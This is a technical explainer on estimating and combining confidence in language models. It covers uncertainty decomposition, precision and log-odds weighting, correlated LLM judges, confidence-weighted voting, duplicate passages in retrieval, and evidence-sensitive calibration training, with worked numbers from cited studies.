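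The common level could still happen to be higher on familiar material, and the experiments give some support for this. On TruthfulQA, the reliability score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 across six models, 0.02 to 0.08 above the best alternative on each. A cleaner test used only the epistemic score to decide when a model should add a second emotion label to a tweet. The epistemic score beat entropy on all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 points. A direct test of the theory would subtract the average logit at each position and repeat the experiments. The remaining logits depend only on the probabilities, so any loss of performance would show how much the common level contributes.

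In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) extend the method to closed models. They train a small model to imitate the closed model's answers, then read the small model's logits. They report an average AUROC gain of 18.2% over the strongest alternatives. But the small model learns only from text, which contains no information about the closed model's common logit level, so the "evidence" measured is the small model's rather than the closed model's.

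### Whether the division fits language models

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often fail to separate the two. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues, who tested a wide range of methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones, and the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as the aleatoric ones. The plotted example was an image classifier, so this is indirect evidence about language models. However, *Why Don't You Know?* cites a study by Tim Tomov and colleagues in which methods for language models performed close to chance when questions were ambiguous.

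Kirchhof and colleagues argue that better estimates wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers disagree about what they are estimating. Suppose a learner has concluded that the probability of "yes" is either 0 or 1, and finds both equally plausible. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 0.693 if the term means disagreement among plausible models, but close to its minimum if the term means how many models remain plausible, since only two are left.

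The entropy formula gives a disagreement of only 0.193 for a learner that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, as the hospitals did before grading any answers. This is odd because the learner has no evidence, yet its disagreement is lower than the 0.368 for two models that give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Grünefeld and colleagues use variance instead partly because of this criticism of mutual information. But variance has the same problem, giving 0.083 for the learner and 0.16 for the two models.

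Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are harder to separate in conversation. When a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty is irreducible if the model must answer at once, but reducible if it can ask which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the classification depends on what the system can do next, and recommend research on missing information, follow-up questions and explanations of why a model is unsure. Ou and colleagues also find the two-way division too crude, and propose four sources of uncertainty: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding procedure. Their comparison of 21 methods only scored ranking, calibration and coverage, so it doesn't show that anyone can measure the four sources separately.

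There are good replies to this criticism. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the distinction helps in choosing training data, where one needs to know whether more examples would reduce the uncertainty, and that an automated system can use a number more easily than an explanation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* agrees that some sources of uncertainty for agents don't fit the two categories, such as noisy observations and messages from other agents. But it treats the claim that two numbers are not enough as a position rather than an established result, because no agent system it reviewed had implemented the alternative.

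An engineer can avoid much of the dispute by defining each kind of uncertainty by the action that reduces it. If clarifying the question makes the model's answers converge, the question was ambiguous for that model. If providing a relevant document makes them converge, the model lacked knowledge. This test requires extra model calls, but it measures what the system needs to choose an action, and the engineer can check that choice against graded results.

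## Combining several estimates according to their precision

A hospital's own test puts a model's accuracy on drug questions at 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An outside laboratory puts it at 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The plain average is 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.056. This is larger than the hospital's 0.05, so the hospital would do better to ignore the laboratory's estimate than to give it equal weight.

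Inverse-variance weighting finds the best compromise. Let w be the hospital's weight and 1 − w the laboratory's. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the variance of the weighted average is:

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

Here σ₁ is the hospital's standard deviation and σ₂ is the laboratory's. The variance is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂². Solving for w gives:

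w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each estimate's weight is therefore its share of the total precision. The precisions are 1/0.05² = 400 and 1/0.10² = 100, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76

Precisions add, so the combined estimate has a precision of 500 and a standard deviation of √(1/500) = 0.045, slightly smaller than the hospital's alone.

The combined estimate's standard deviation doesn't depend on how far apart the two estimates are. It would still be 0.045 if the laboratory had reported 0.20, which would make the gap 0.60. The gap between independent estimates has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.11. The actual gap of 0.20 is 1.8 times that, which chance could explain, but a gap of 0.60 would be more than five times that and would suggest that the two tests measured different things.

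The errors may also be correlated, for example because both tests use an answer key with the same mistakes. If the correlation is ρ, the variance gains a term 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂, and the hospital's best weight becomes:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the hospital's estimate is (0.0100 − 0.0025)/(0.0125 − 0.0050) = 1, so the laboratory's estimate gets no weight. Whenever the hospital's estimate is off by some amount, the laboratory's is off by the same amount on average, plus noise of its own, so it can't help correct the hospital's error. An engineer who kept the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would report a standard deviation of 0.045 when the true figure was 0.053, which is larger than that of the hospital's test alone.

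When the correlation exceeds 0.5, the laboratory's weight turns negative. At a correlation of 0.8, the weight is −0.33 and the combined estimate is 0.87, higher than either input. This makes sense if both tests share an error that affects the laboratory more, because the truth then probably lies above the hospital's figure, farther from the laboratory's. But the result is very sensitive to errors in the correlation, so with few graded answers it is safer not to let the weight fall below zero.

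For n equally noisy estimates with the same correlation between every pair, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

### Spending a budget on several judges

Inverse-variance weighting suits judges that give scores, such as a mark out of ten for helpfulness. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, studied how to spend a fixed sum on judges that differ in price and noise. If judge j scores a response Nⱼ times, with mean score s̄ⱼ and variance σⱼ², the combined estimate is:

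ŝ = Σ (Nⱼ/σⱼ²) s̄ⱼ / Σ (Nⱼ/σⱼ²)

They proved that each response should be scored by only one judge, the one with the lowest product of price and variance. Suppose one judge costs 1p per score with a variance of 0.04, and another costs 5p with a variance of 0.01. Spending 5p buys either five scores from the cheaper judge, whose mean has a variance of 0.008, or one score from the other, with a variance of 0.010, so the cheaper judge is better value. To minimise the total squared error, each response's share of the budget should be proportional to the square root of its judge's price times variance. At the same price, a response with four times the variance therefore gets twice the money.

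The variances are unknown at the start, so Lee and colleagues' method works in two phases. Every judge first scores every response a few times, which gives a rough estimate of the variance for each pair of judge and response. The method adds a margin to each estimated standard deviation, because a judge whose first few scores happen to match would otherwise look perfectly precise. It then allocates the rest of the budget according to these estimates. They tested the method by resampling scores that three models had given to responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Its error was lower than that of an equal split between judges, and approached that of an allocation based on the true variances as the budget grew.

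The error on HelpSteer2 levelled off above zero, however, possibly because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus scores used as the truth. Averaging more scores reduces noise but not bias. A judge that gives every response 7 out of 10 has zero variance, so the formula would give it unlimited weight. Variance over repeated scores measures only a judge's consistency, so an engineer needs responses with known scores to check whether it is accurate.

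### Averaging probabilities or adding log-odds

A precision-weighted average always lies between its inputs as long as the weights are positive. This is appropriate when averaging two measurements of the same quantity, but not when combining two separate pieces of evidence about one answer. Suppose an answer has an even chance of being right. A drug database alone would raise that probability to 0.80, and an independent textbook alone would raise it to 0.60. Both support the answer, so together they should raise the probability above 0.80.

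Independent evidence multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), so it adds to their logarithm:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + ln(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

Here π is the starting probability, which the formula subtracts once because both p₁ and p₂ already include it. If π is 0.50, the combined odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, or a probability of 0.86. If π were 0.70, the source that gave the answer 0.60 would be evidence against it, and the combined probability would be 0.72.

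| What the numbers 0.80 and 0.60 are | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of one quantity, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.10 | Precision-weighted average | 0.76 |
| Forecasts from two models, one of them reliable, with no way to tell which | Plain average of the probabilities | 0.70 |
| Independent evidence, starting from 0.50 | Add the log-odds | 0.86 |
| Independent evidence, starting from 0.70 | Add the log-odds and subtract the starting log-odds | 0.72 |

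Language models usually fall between these cases. They learn from overlapping text, so if two models both give 0.80, their estimates together reflect more evidence than one model's but less than two independent sources'. Averaging the estimates therefore tends to give too little confidence, while adding their log-odds tends to give too much.

### Learning a judge's weight from its record

Many judges return only "correct" or "incorrect", so the weight of a verdict has to come from the judge's record. If a judge is right with probability a, its "correct" multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a), and its "incorrect" divides them by the same amount. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* estimates this from graded items. A judge that was right c times out of n gets the weight:

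ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1))

A judge right 9 times in 10 gets a weight of ln(10/2) = 1.61, and one right 90 times in 100 gets ln(91/11) = 2.11. Both records are 90% right, but the shorter one gets less weight because adding one to both the right and wrong counts pulls it further towards an even split.

If the judge with ten graded items returns "correct" and the judge with a hundred returns "incorrect", the log-odds that the answer is right are 1.61 − 2.11 = −0.50, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.50) = 0.38.

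This calculation starts from even odds, which is reasonable when a judge picks the better of two responses shown in random order. When judges check a model's answers one at a time, it should start from the model's accuracy. If 70% of the answers are right, the engineer adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the log odds, and the probability rises from 0.38 to 0.59.

The formula also assumes that a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time on a set where 90% of the answers are right, but its verdicts carry no information. Measuring the judge's accuracy separately on right and wrong answers solves this. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a verdict of "correct" adds only ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.86 to the log-odds, while a verdict of "incorrect" subtracts ln(0.60/0.05) = 2.48.

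A judge that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* argues against discarding weak judges because one that is reliably right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time.

The method was much better at choosing answers than at producing probabilities. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, log-odds weights for 38 judges picked the right response 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a majority vote. But the pooled probabilities had a log score of 1.22, far worse than the 0.69 from stating 50% every time. They were pushed close to 0 or 1 because the weights were calculated as if the judges were independent, although many came from the same model families.

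After recalibration, the log score fell to 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the five most accurate judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* takes such results as evidence for keeping every judge. But the scores are surprisingly good. A log score of 0.016 means a typical probability of about 98% for the right response, even though the votes had picked the wrong one in a quarter of the pairs. A recalibration curve with three parameters can't correct that many wrong choices unless the labels or the verdicts are heavily skewed towards one side. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about tasks with balanced labels.

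### When judges make the same mistakes

Counting the same evidence twice can change the answer as well as exaggerate the confidence. Suppose judges A and B are each right 80% of the time and return "correct", while judge C is right 90% of the time and returns "incorrect". If the judges are independent and the prior odds are even, the log-odds of "correct" are 1.39 + 1.39 − 2.20 = 0.58, a probability of 0.64. If B is a copy of A, its vote adds no evidence, and the probability is 0.31. The same would apply to two documents that repeat one press release.

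*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that assumes judges are independent can keep making a constant share of errors however many judges are added, even when every judge is better than chance. This happens because most of the judges sometimes agree on the wrong answer, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence.

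Their own method models the dependence between each pair of judges. If the dependence is the same for right and wrong answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights corrected for redundancy. If it differs, the rule also needs a term for each pair:

log-odds = b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

Jⱼ is 1 if judge j returns "correct" and 0 otherwise, and the second sum covers every pair of judges. The pair terms let agreement between two judges count for more or less than the sum of their votes. This method beat the standard ones on tests of relevance, toxicity and summaries with six judges. But nine judges would need 36 pair terms, and estimating that many takes a lot of data.

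*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent evidence a panel of nine models from seven developers provides. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the formula for equally correlated estimates gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.18 independent votes.

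When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. A judge in this panel was right about 68% of the time. If its errors split evenly between the other two labels, its vote multiplies the odds of its label against each alternative by 0.68/0.16 = 4.25. Two independent votes for the same label would then give that label a probability of 4.25²/(4.25² + 2) = 0.90 of being correct, close to the 90.9% accuracy that Kohli observed when all nine agreed.

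Choosing judges from different developers did not help much. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Better weights did not help much either:

| Method on Kohli's main dataset | Accuracy |
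|---|---|
| Best single judge | 71.8% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy on graded items | 72.2% |
| Prediction for independent judges with the same error rates | 94.0% |

Weights based on the full set of correlations were unstable. They closed a fifth of the gap to the independent prediction on one dataset, but did worse than a majority vote on another.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed and treated the majority label as correct. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers.

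A panel can outperform each of its judges even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt within the same family.

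### Performance weights for panels of models

In the 1990s, the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to combine forecasts from human experts. It tests each expert on "seed" questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who score well. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted this to language models. Each model states a probability for every option, and its weight depends on Sᵢ, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answers on the seed questions for that subject:

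wᵢ = exp(τSᵢ) / Σ exp(τSₘ)

The panel's probability for an option is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. With τ set to 1, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to right answers. These weights differ only modestly between models. On the MMLU test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a log score of 0.33 and GPT-5.4 had a log score of 0.58. As a pair, they would get weights of 56% and 44%, even though Claude's accuracy was eight points higher.

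The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question. The last panel includes five artificial models that are confidently wrong about economics, and its row covers only economics questions.

| Panel | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal average | Cooke weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 87.8% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
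| Seven models of mixed quality | 88.0% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Three strong models and five corrupted ones | Not reported | 71.6% | 67.4% | 88.9% |

Cooke weights kept weak models from lowering the panel's accuracy, but the weighted panel of seven models was barely more accurate than the best single model. It did make fewer confident mistakes, giving a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model.

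The weights are also estimates, and they are noisy when based on few seed questions. With five seed questions per subject, the panel of seven models got 85.9% right when each model had a separate weight for each subject, and 86.5% when each had one weight for all subjects. With fifty per subject, the subject-specific weights were more accurate, at 87.4% against 86.8%.

Cooke's method scores each model separately, so it doesn't detect shared errors, and three copies of a good model would get three full weights. This does less harm than it would with log-odds, because an average can't be more confident than the most confident estimate in it.

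### Weighting votes from one model

An engineer with a single model can sample several answers and take the most common one. Weighting each answer by a confidence score could reduce the number of samples needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that chooses the right one of two answers 60% of the time. A majority vote needs about 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than 10 would be enough if right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones.

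In their method, confidence-informed self-consistency, sample i has confidence cᵢ and gets the weight:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σ exp(cⱼ/T)

The answer with the largest total weight wins. The constant T, which the engineer tunes on graded questions, sets how much confidence matters compared with the number of votes. Suppose a model answers "the Vistula" once with a confidence of 0.9 and "the Oder" twice, with confidences of 0.5 and 0.6. The Oder wins with 59% of the weight when T is 1, but the Vistula wins with 61% when T is 0.3.

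The tests covered nine models and four sets of questions. Weighting votes by P(True) worked best. With ten samples, it was as accurate as a majority vote with 18.6 samples, so it needed 46% fewer. When both methods used ten samples, it was 1.1% more accurate in relative terms. Weighting by stated confidence from 0 to 100 gave a gain of 0.4%.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, took the confidence from the reasoning that precedes each answer. At each token, they averaged the negative log-probabilities of the k most likely tokens:

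C = −(1/k) × Σ ln P(j)

C is high when one token has most of the probability, because this leaves very low probabilities for the others. They averaged C over all the reasoning, its least confident stretches or its last 2,048 tokens. They used this average to weight each sample's vote, and in most tests they also discarded the samples with the lowest confidence.

Weighting alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points across 14 combinations of model and test, using 512 samples and confidence averaged over all the reasoning. Discarding samples had much larger effects. The table compares a majority vote over all 512 samples with a weighted vote over the 10% with the most confident endings.

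| Model | Mathematics competition | Majority vote | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

HMMT has only 30 problems, so the largest gain in the table comes from about four problems and the largest loss from about one. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 repetitions, but these reused the same problems and pool of samples, so they can't show how the method would do on new problems. The method reduces computation more consistently than it improves accuracy. A version that stops a sample as soon as its confidence drops too low used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a majority vote with up to 512 samples, and its accuracy was usually similar or higher.

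### The evidence against confidence-weighted votes

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) tested seven methods of weighting votes on eight models and five sets of questions, with eight samples per question. Weighting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations, after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

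This shows that any gain was small, but it doesn't rule one out. At that rate of disagreement, the two votes would differ on about 8 of the 500 problems in the largest set. Even if the weighted vote won all eight, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.008, well above the roughly 0.0002 that the correction requires for the best of 280 results. Weighting raised accuracy on the largest set by an average of 0.15 percentage points. Taubenfeld and colleagues pooled results over thousands of questions, which makes a gain of around 1% much easier to detect.

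The 46% saving in samples also sounds more impressive than the gain in accuracy behind it. The accuracy of a majority vote rises more and more slowly as samples are added, so matching even a small improvement takes many extra samples. The saving may matter to an engineer who pays for every sample, but it will make little difference to the number of right answers.

One reason for the small gains is that confidence ranks answers to the same question poorly. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The right answer had the higher confidence in 62.3% of pairs with P(True) and 56.1% with stated confidence from 0 to 100, where chance is 50%. Probes on a model's activations have the same weakness. Good calibration doesn't fix this, because confidence that reflects only the question's difficulty can be well calibrated and still give every vote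 on that question equal weight. The best-calibrated source in their comparison was the least useful for voting.

Confidence weights that only weakly rank correct samples above incorrect ones rarely overturn a majority. If eight samples split five to three, the three need an average weight more than 1.67 times that of the five to win. To correct a wrong majority, the weights would have to strongly favor the correct samples on the questions where most samples are wrong.

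Correlated errors make this harder. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If five wrong samples consist of three 12s and two 15s, 4 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.4. Althoubi then compared two Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, changing nothing else. Reasoning raised the probability for both models on all five sets of questions, typically by 0.13. Wrong answers that match have more combined weight, and if the model gives the same mistake high confidence each time, weighting by confidence increases it further.

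Reasoning also left fewer questions that weighting could correct, because the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled on the main mathematics set, where voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement with or without reasoning.

A weight that works well in one setting can also be harmful in another. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, a higher probability for the answer's tokens was associated with correct answers. When it reasoned first, which often settles the answer before the model writes it, Althoubi's fitted weight for this probability was negative.

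Althoubi's negative result covers weighting samples but not discarding them, and Althoubi used 8 samples where Fu and colleagues used 512. Discarding nine tenths of the votes can change the majority answer even when mild weights don't, and with 512 samples about 51 votes remain. Without discarding, Fu and colleagues' weights also made almost no difference, so the two studies agree about weighting.

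Information from outside the model offers more room for improvement. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, used a separate model, trained to check reasoning steps, to give each sample a score s. If the answering model is right with probability q and there are m candidate answers, the best weight for a vote is:

w = ln(P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)) + ln(q(m − 1)/(1 − q))

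With q at 0.5 and five candidates, the second term is 1.39. A score that is five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones adds ln(1/5) = −1.61, so the total is −0.22 and the sample counts against its own answer. If the checker's raw score is used as the weight, a sample can't count against its answer, because even a very low score adds a little support.

Kuang and colleagues learned the weights from graded answers for 35 pairings of five answering models with seven checkers, and the best weights varied greatly between pairings. On average, learned weights matched voting with raw scores with 37% of the computation on one mathematics set and 21% on another. The formula assumes that samples are independent once the right answer is fixed. Althoubi's results contradict this, so the totals are better for choosing an answer than as probabilities.

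### Checks before trusting the weights

An engineer can test a set of weights with a few hundred graded answers that played no part in choosing them:

- Compare the weighted result with a plain majority vote, an equal average and the best single model. Report how many decisions the weights changed and how many of those changes were right. If they changed only a handful, the test can't show whether they help.
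- Measure how often pairs of judges are wrong together. Two judges that are each wrong 30% of the time should both be wrong on 9% of items if they are independent. If the figure is 18%, the correlation is (0.18 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.43. In Kohli's tests, the number of effective votes settled after about 200 items.
- Look at accuracy where all the judges or samples agree. If the pooled confidence there is 99.9% and accuracy is 91%, the method is counting shared evidence several times.
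- For votes within one model, check how often confidence ranks a right answer above a wrong one to the same question. AUROC over the whole test doesn't measure this.
- Look at the spread of the confidence values, which is often narrow for stated confidence, as Zhang and colleagues also found. Weights that all lie between 0.90 and 1.00 will almost never change a vote.
- Fit the weights separately on two halves of the graded answers. If a judge ranks near the top in one half and near the bottom in the other, equal weights are safer.
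- Repeat the tests after any change of model, prompt, subject or reasoning mode.

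## Making confidence follow the evidence the model has seen

A model's chance of answering correctly can change when it gets a new document or test result, and its confidence should change by the same amount. If a biopsy report raises a model's share of correct diagnoses from 40% to 100%, the model's confidence should rise by 60 percentage points. A test that shows each question with only one set of evidence can't measure whether confidence changes by the right amount.

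### How far a document should move confidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a document favours a claim. It is the probability of finding such a document if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Each new document multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose three web pages support a claim, and each is three times as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. If the pages are independent, even odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 0.96. But if the second and third pages copy the first, they would repeat its claim whether or not the claim was true. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability at 0.75.

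Partial copying falls in between. Suppose pages support a true claim 75% of the time and a false one 25% of the time, and there is a 50% chance that the second page copied the first. If the first page supports the claim, the second will too with probability 0.875 if the claim is true and 0.625 if it is false. The second page's support therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.75 to 0.81.

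An irrelevant page also has a likelihood ratio of 1. A page that contradicts the claim as strongly as the first page supports it has a ratio of 1/3, which brings the probability back to 0.50.

These ratios give the probability that a claim is true, which can differ from the probability that a model will answer correctly. An irrelevant page doesn't change the probability that the claim is true, but if it distracts the model and lowers its accuracy from 80% to 70%, the model's confidence in its answer should fall by 10 points.

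### Copies in retrieved text

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. These searches often return the same fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 48 questions about long documents that state the relevant fact on more than one page. For about half of the questions, the top five results included both the reference page and another page that stated the same fact.

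Models can mistake this repetition for agreement. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models up to ten documents that all opposed the answer the models would otherwise give. Only distinct documents changed the answer when there were one or two, but paraphrases of the same information became more effective as the number grew. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites a study in which word-for-word repeats from one source swayed models as much as real agreement among several sources.

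Repetition matters less when the model already has the evidence it needs. In *CUE-R* (2026), duplicating a piece of evidence left accuracy unchanged, while removing it lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. Removing it also increased the error in the model's confidence, which suggests that confidence didn't fall as far as accuracy.

Exact copies are easy to delete, and *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that deleting them caused no measurable loss of answer quality. But removing exact copies doesn't catch ten news articles rewritten from one press release. An engineer has to group such passages by origin and count each group once.

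### Training confidence across evidence states

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, introduced a training method called SuffiCE. It estimates P(IK), the chance that the model will answer correctly, for each evidence state, meaning a question together with the evidence shown. The method has four steps:

1. Build several evidence states for each question. In a clinical case, each state contains the patient's history and a different selection of examination findings, scans and test results.
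2. Sample ten answers in each state and grade them. The share that are right is the training target.
3. Show the model the same evidence and ask whether it should answer now ("A") or seek more information ("S"). The confidence is the probability of "A" relative to "S", calculated with the same two-way formula as P(True).
4. Train a copy of the model to bring this confidence c close to the measured share p̂, by minimising −p̂ ln c − (1 − p̂) ln(1 − c).

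The formula in the last step is the log score averaged over the ten answers. It uses soft labels, which are fractions rather than just right or wrong. If seven of the ten answers are right, a confidence of 0.7 gets the best score. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the true probability, but the estimate is unbiased, so a confidence equal to the true probability still gets the best expected score.

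The target confidence depends on the model as well as the evidence. A model that remembers a fact can answer correctly without the document that contains it, so its confidence should be high even when the evidence is incomplete.

### Why calibration alone is not enough

Li and colleagues split the squared error of confidence into two parts. For the evidence states of one question:

mean squared error = (mean confidence − mean success)² + variance of (confidence − success)

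The first part is the error in the question's average confidence. The second is zero only if confidence changes by exactly as much as success between every pair of states. One of their cases is a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel obstruction caused by missing nerve cells. The model was Qwen3.5-9B:

| Evidence shown | Share of answers right | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
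|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The mean success is 0.60. The next table applies the formula to the model's confidence and to a constant 0.60:

| Confidence | Error in the average | Error in the changes | Total |
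|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.255 |
| 0.60 in every state | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| After training | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

The constant is perfectly calibrated over these five states, but it is the same with and without the biopsy, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to order one. Training fixed most of the problem in this case, but when the model had seen only the history, its confidence was still 0.50 and only 20% of its answers were right.

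### What SuffiCE achieved

Li and colleagues tested four models on three datasets. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions, and the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. MedQA asks for a diagnosis in free text, based on medical exam questions. MuSiQue questions require three linked facts from Wikipedia. The results for Kimi K2.6, the only model in the test from outside the Qwen family, were:

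| Source of confidence | Brier score, MIMIC | AUROC, MIMIC | Change correlation, MIMIC | Brier score, MuSiQue | Change correlation, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" against "S", untrained | 0.219 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.184 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.174 | 0.41 |
| Platt scaling | 0.124 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.142 | 0.43 |
| SuffiCE | 0.105 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.134 | 0.63 |

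The change correlation measures whether confidence rises most when added evidence raises the success rate most. These Brier scores compare confidence with the share of ten answers that were right, so they are lower than ordinary Brier scores and can't be compared with them.

Most of the improvement in the Brier score on MIMIC came from correcting the overall level of confidence. Kimi was right 82% of the time, and always stating 82% would have scored at most 0.148, well below the 0.219 before training. Platt scaling, which rescales confidence without changing its ranking of states, achieved five sixths of SuffiCE's improvement. SuffiCE's higher AUROC and change correlation are stronger evidence in its favor, because Platt scaling did not improve those measures on MIMIC.

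One question in MuSiQue asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The first two supporting paragraphs identify Islam and then Ali, but only the third names the arbitrator. On questions of this type, the untrained model's confidence reached 0.71 after the first two supporting paragraphs, although only 6% of answers were right. SuffiCE training lowered that confidence to 0.16. Whenever the model was given paragraphs, it received exactly three, including unhelpful ones where necessary, so it couldn't judge the evidence by its length.

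On MuSiQue, however, SuffiCE may have learned little more than to recognise whether the last paragraph is present. Among questions with the same kind of evidence, the correlation between Kimi's confidence and its success rose only from 0.16 to 0.22. On MIMIC the same correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.50, so the training there taught the model more about individual cases.

Varying the evidence during training was important. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on complete evidence for the same number of steps, its Brier score on MIMIC was 0.130, compared with 0.098 for SuffiCE, and its change correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.39.

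The level of confidence didn't transfer between datasets. Qwen3.5-9B was right half the time on MedQA and 81% of the time on MIMIC, and after training on MedQA it was too cautious on MIMIC. Its Brier score on MIMIC was 0.167, worse than the 0.124 it had without training, although its AUROC improved from 0.69 to 0.75. An engineer would therefore need some graded answers from the new setting to correct the level.

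The experiments also used prepared sets of evidence, with the models' reasoning mode turned off, so they don't show how well the method works when a model reasons at length or chooses which test to order next.

### Stated confidence with noisy passages

Noisy retrieved passages can be unrelated to the question, related but unhelpful, or wrong. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how each kind affects stated confidence by giving models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two noisy passages. Unrelated and unhelpful passages raised average confidence, although they added no support for the answer. Passages that supported a wrong answer caused the largest increase in calibration error, because confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone.

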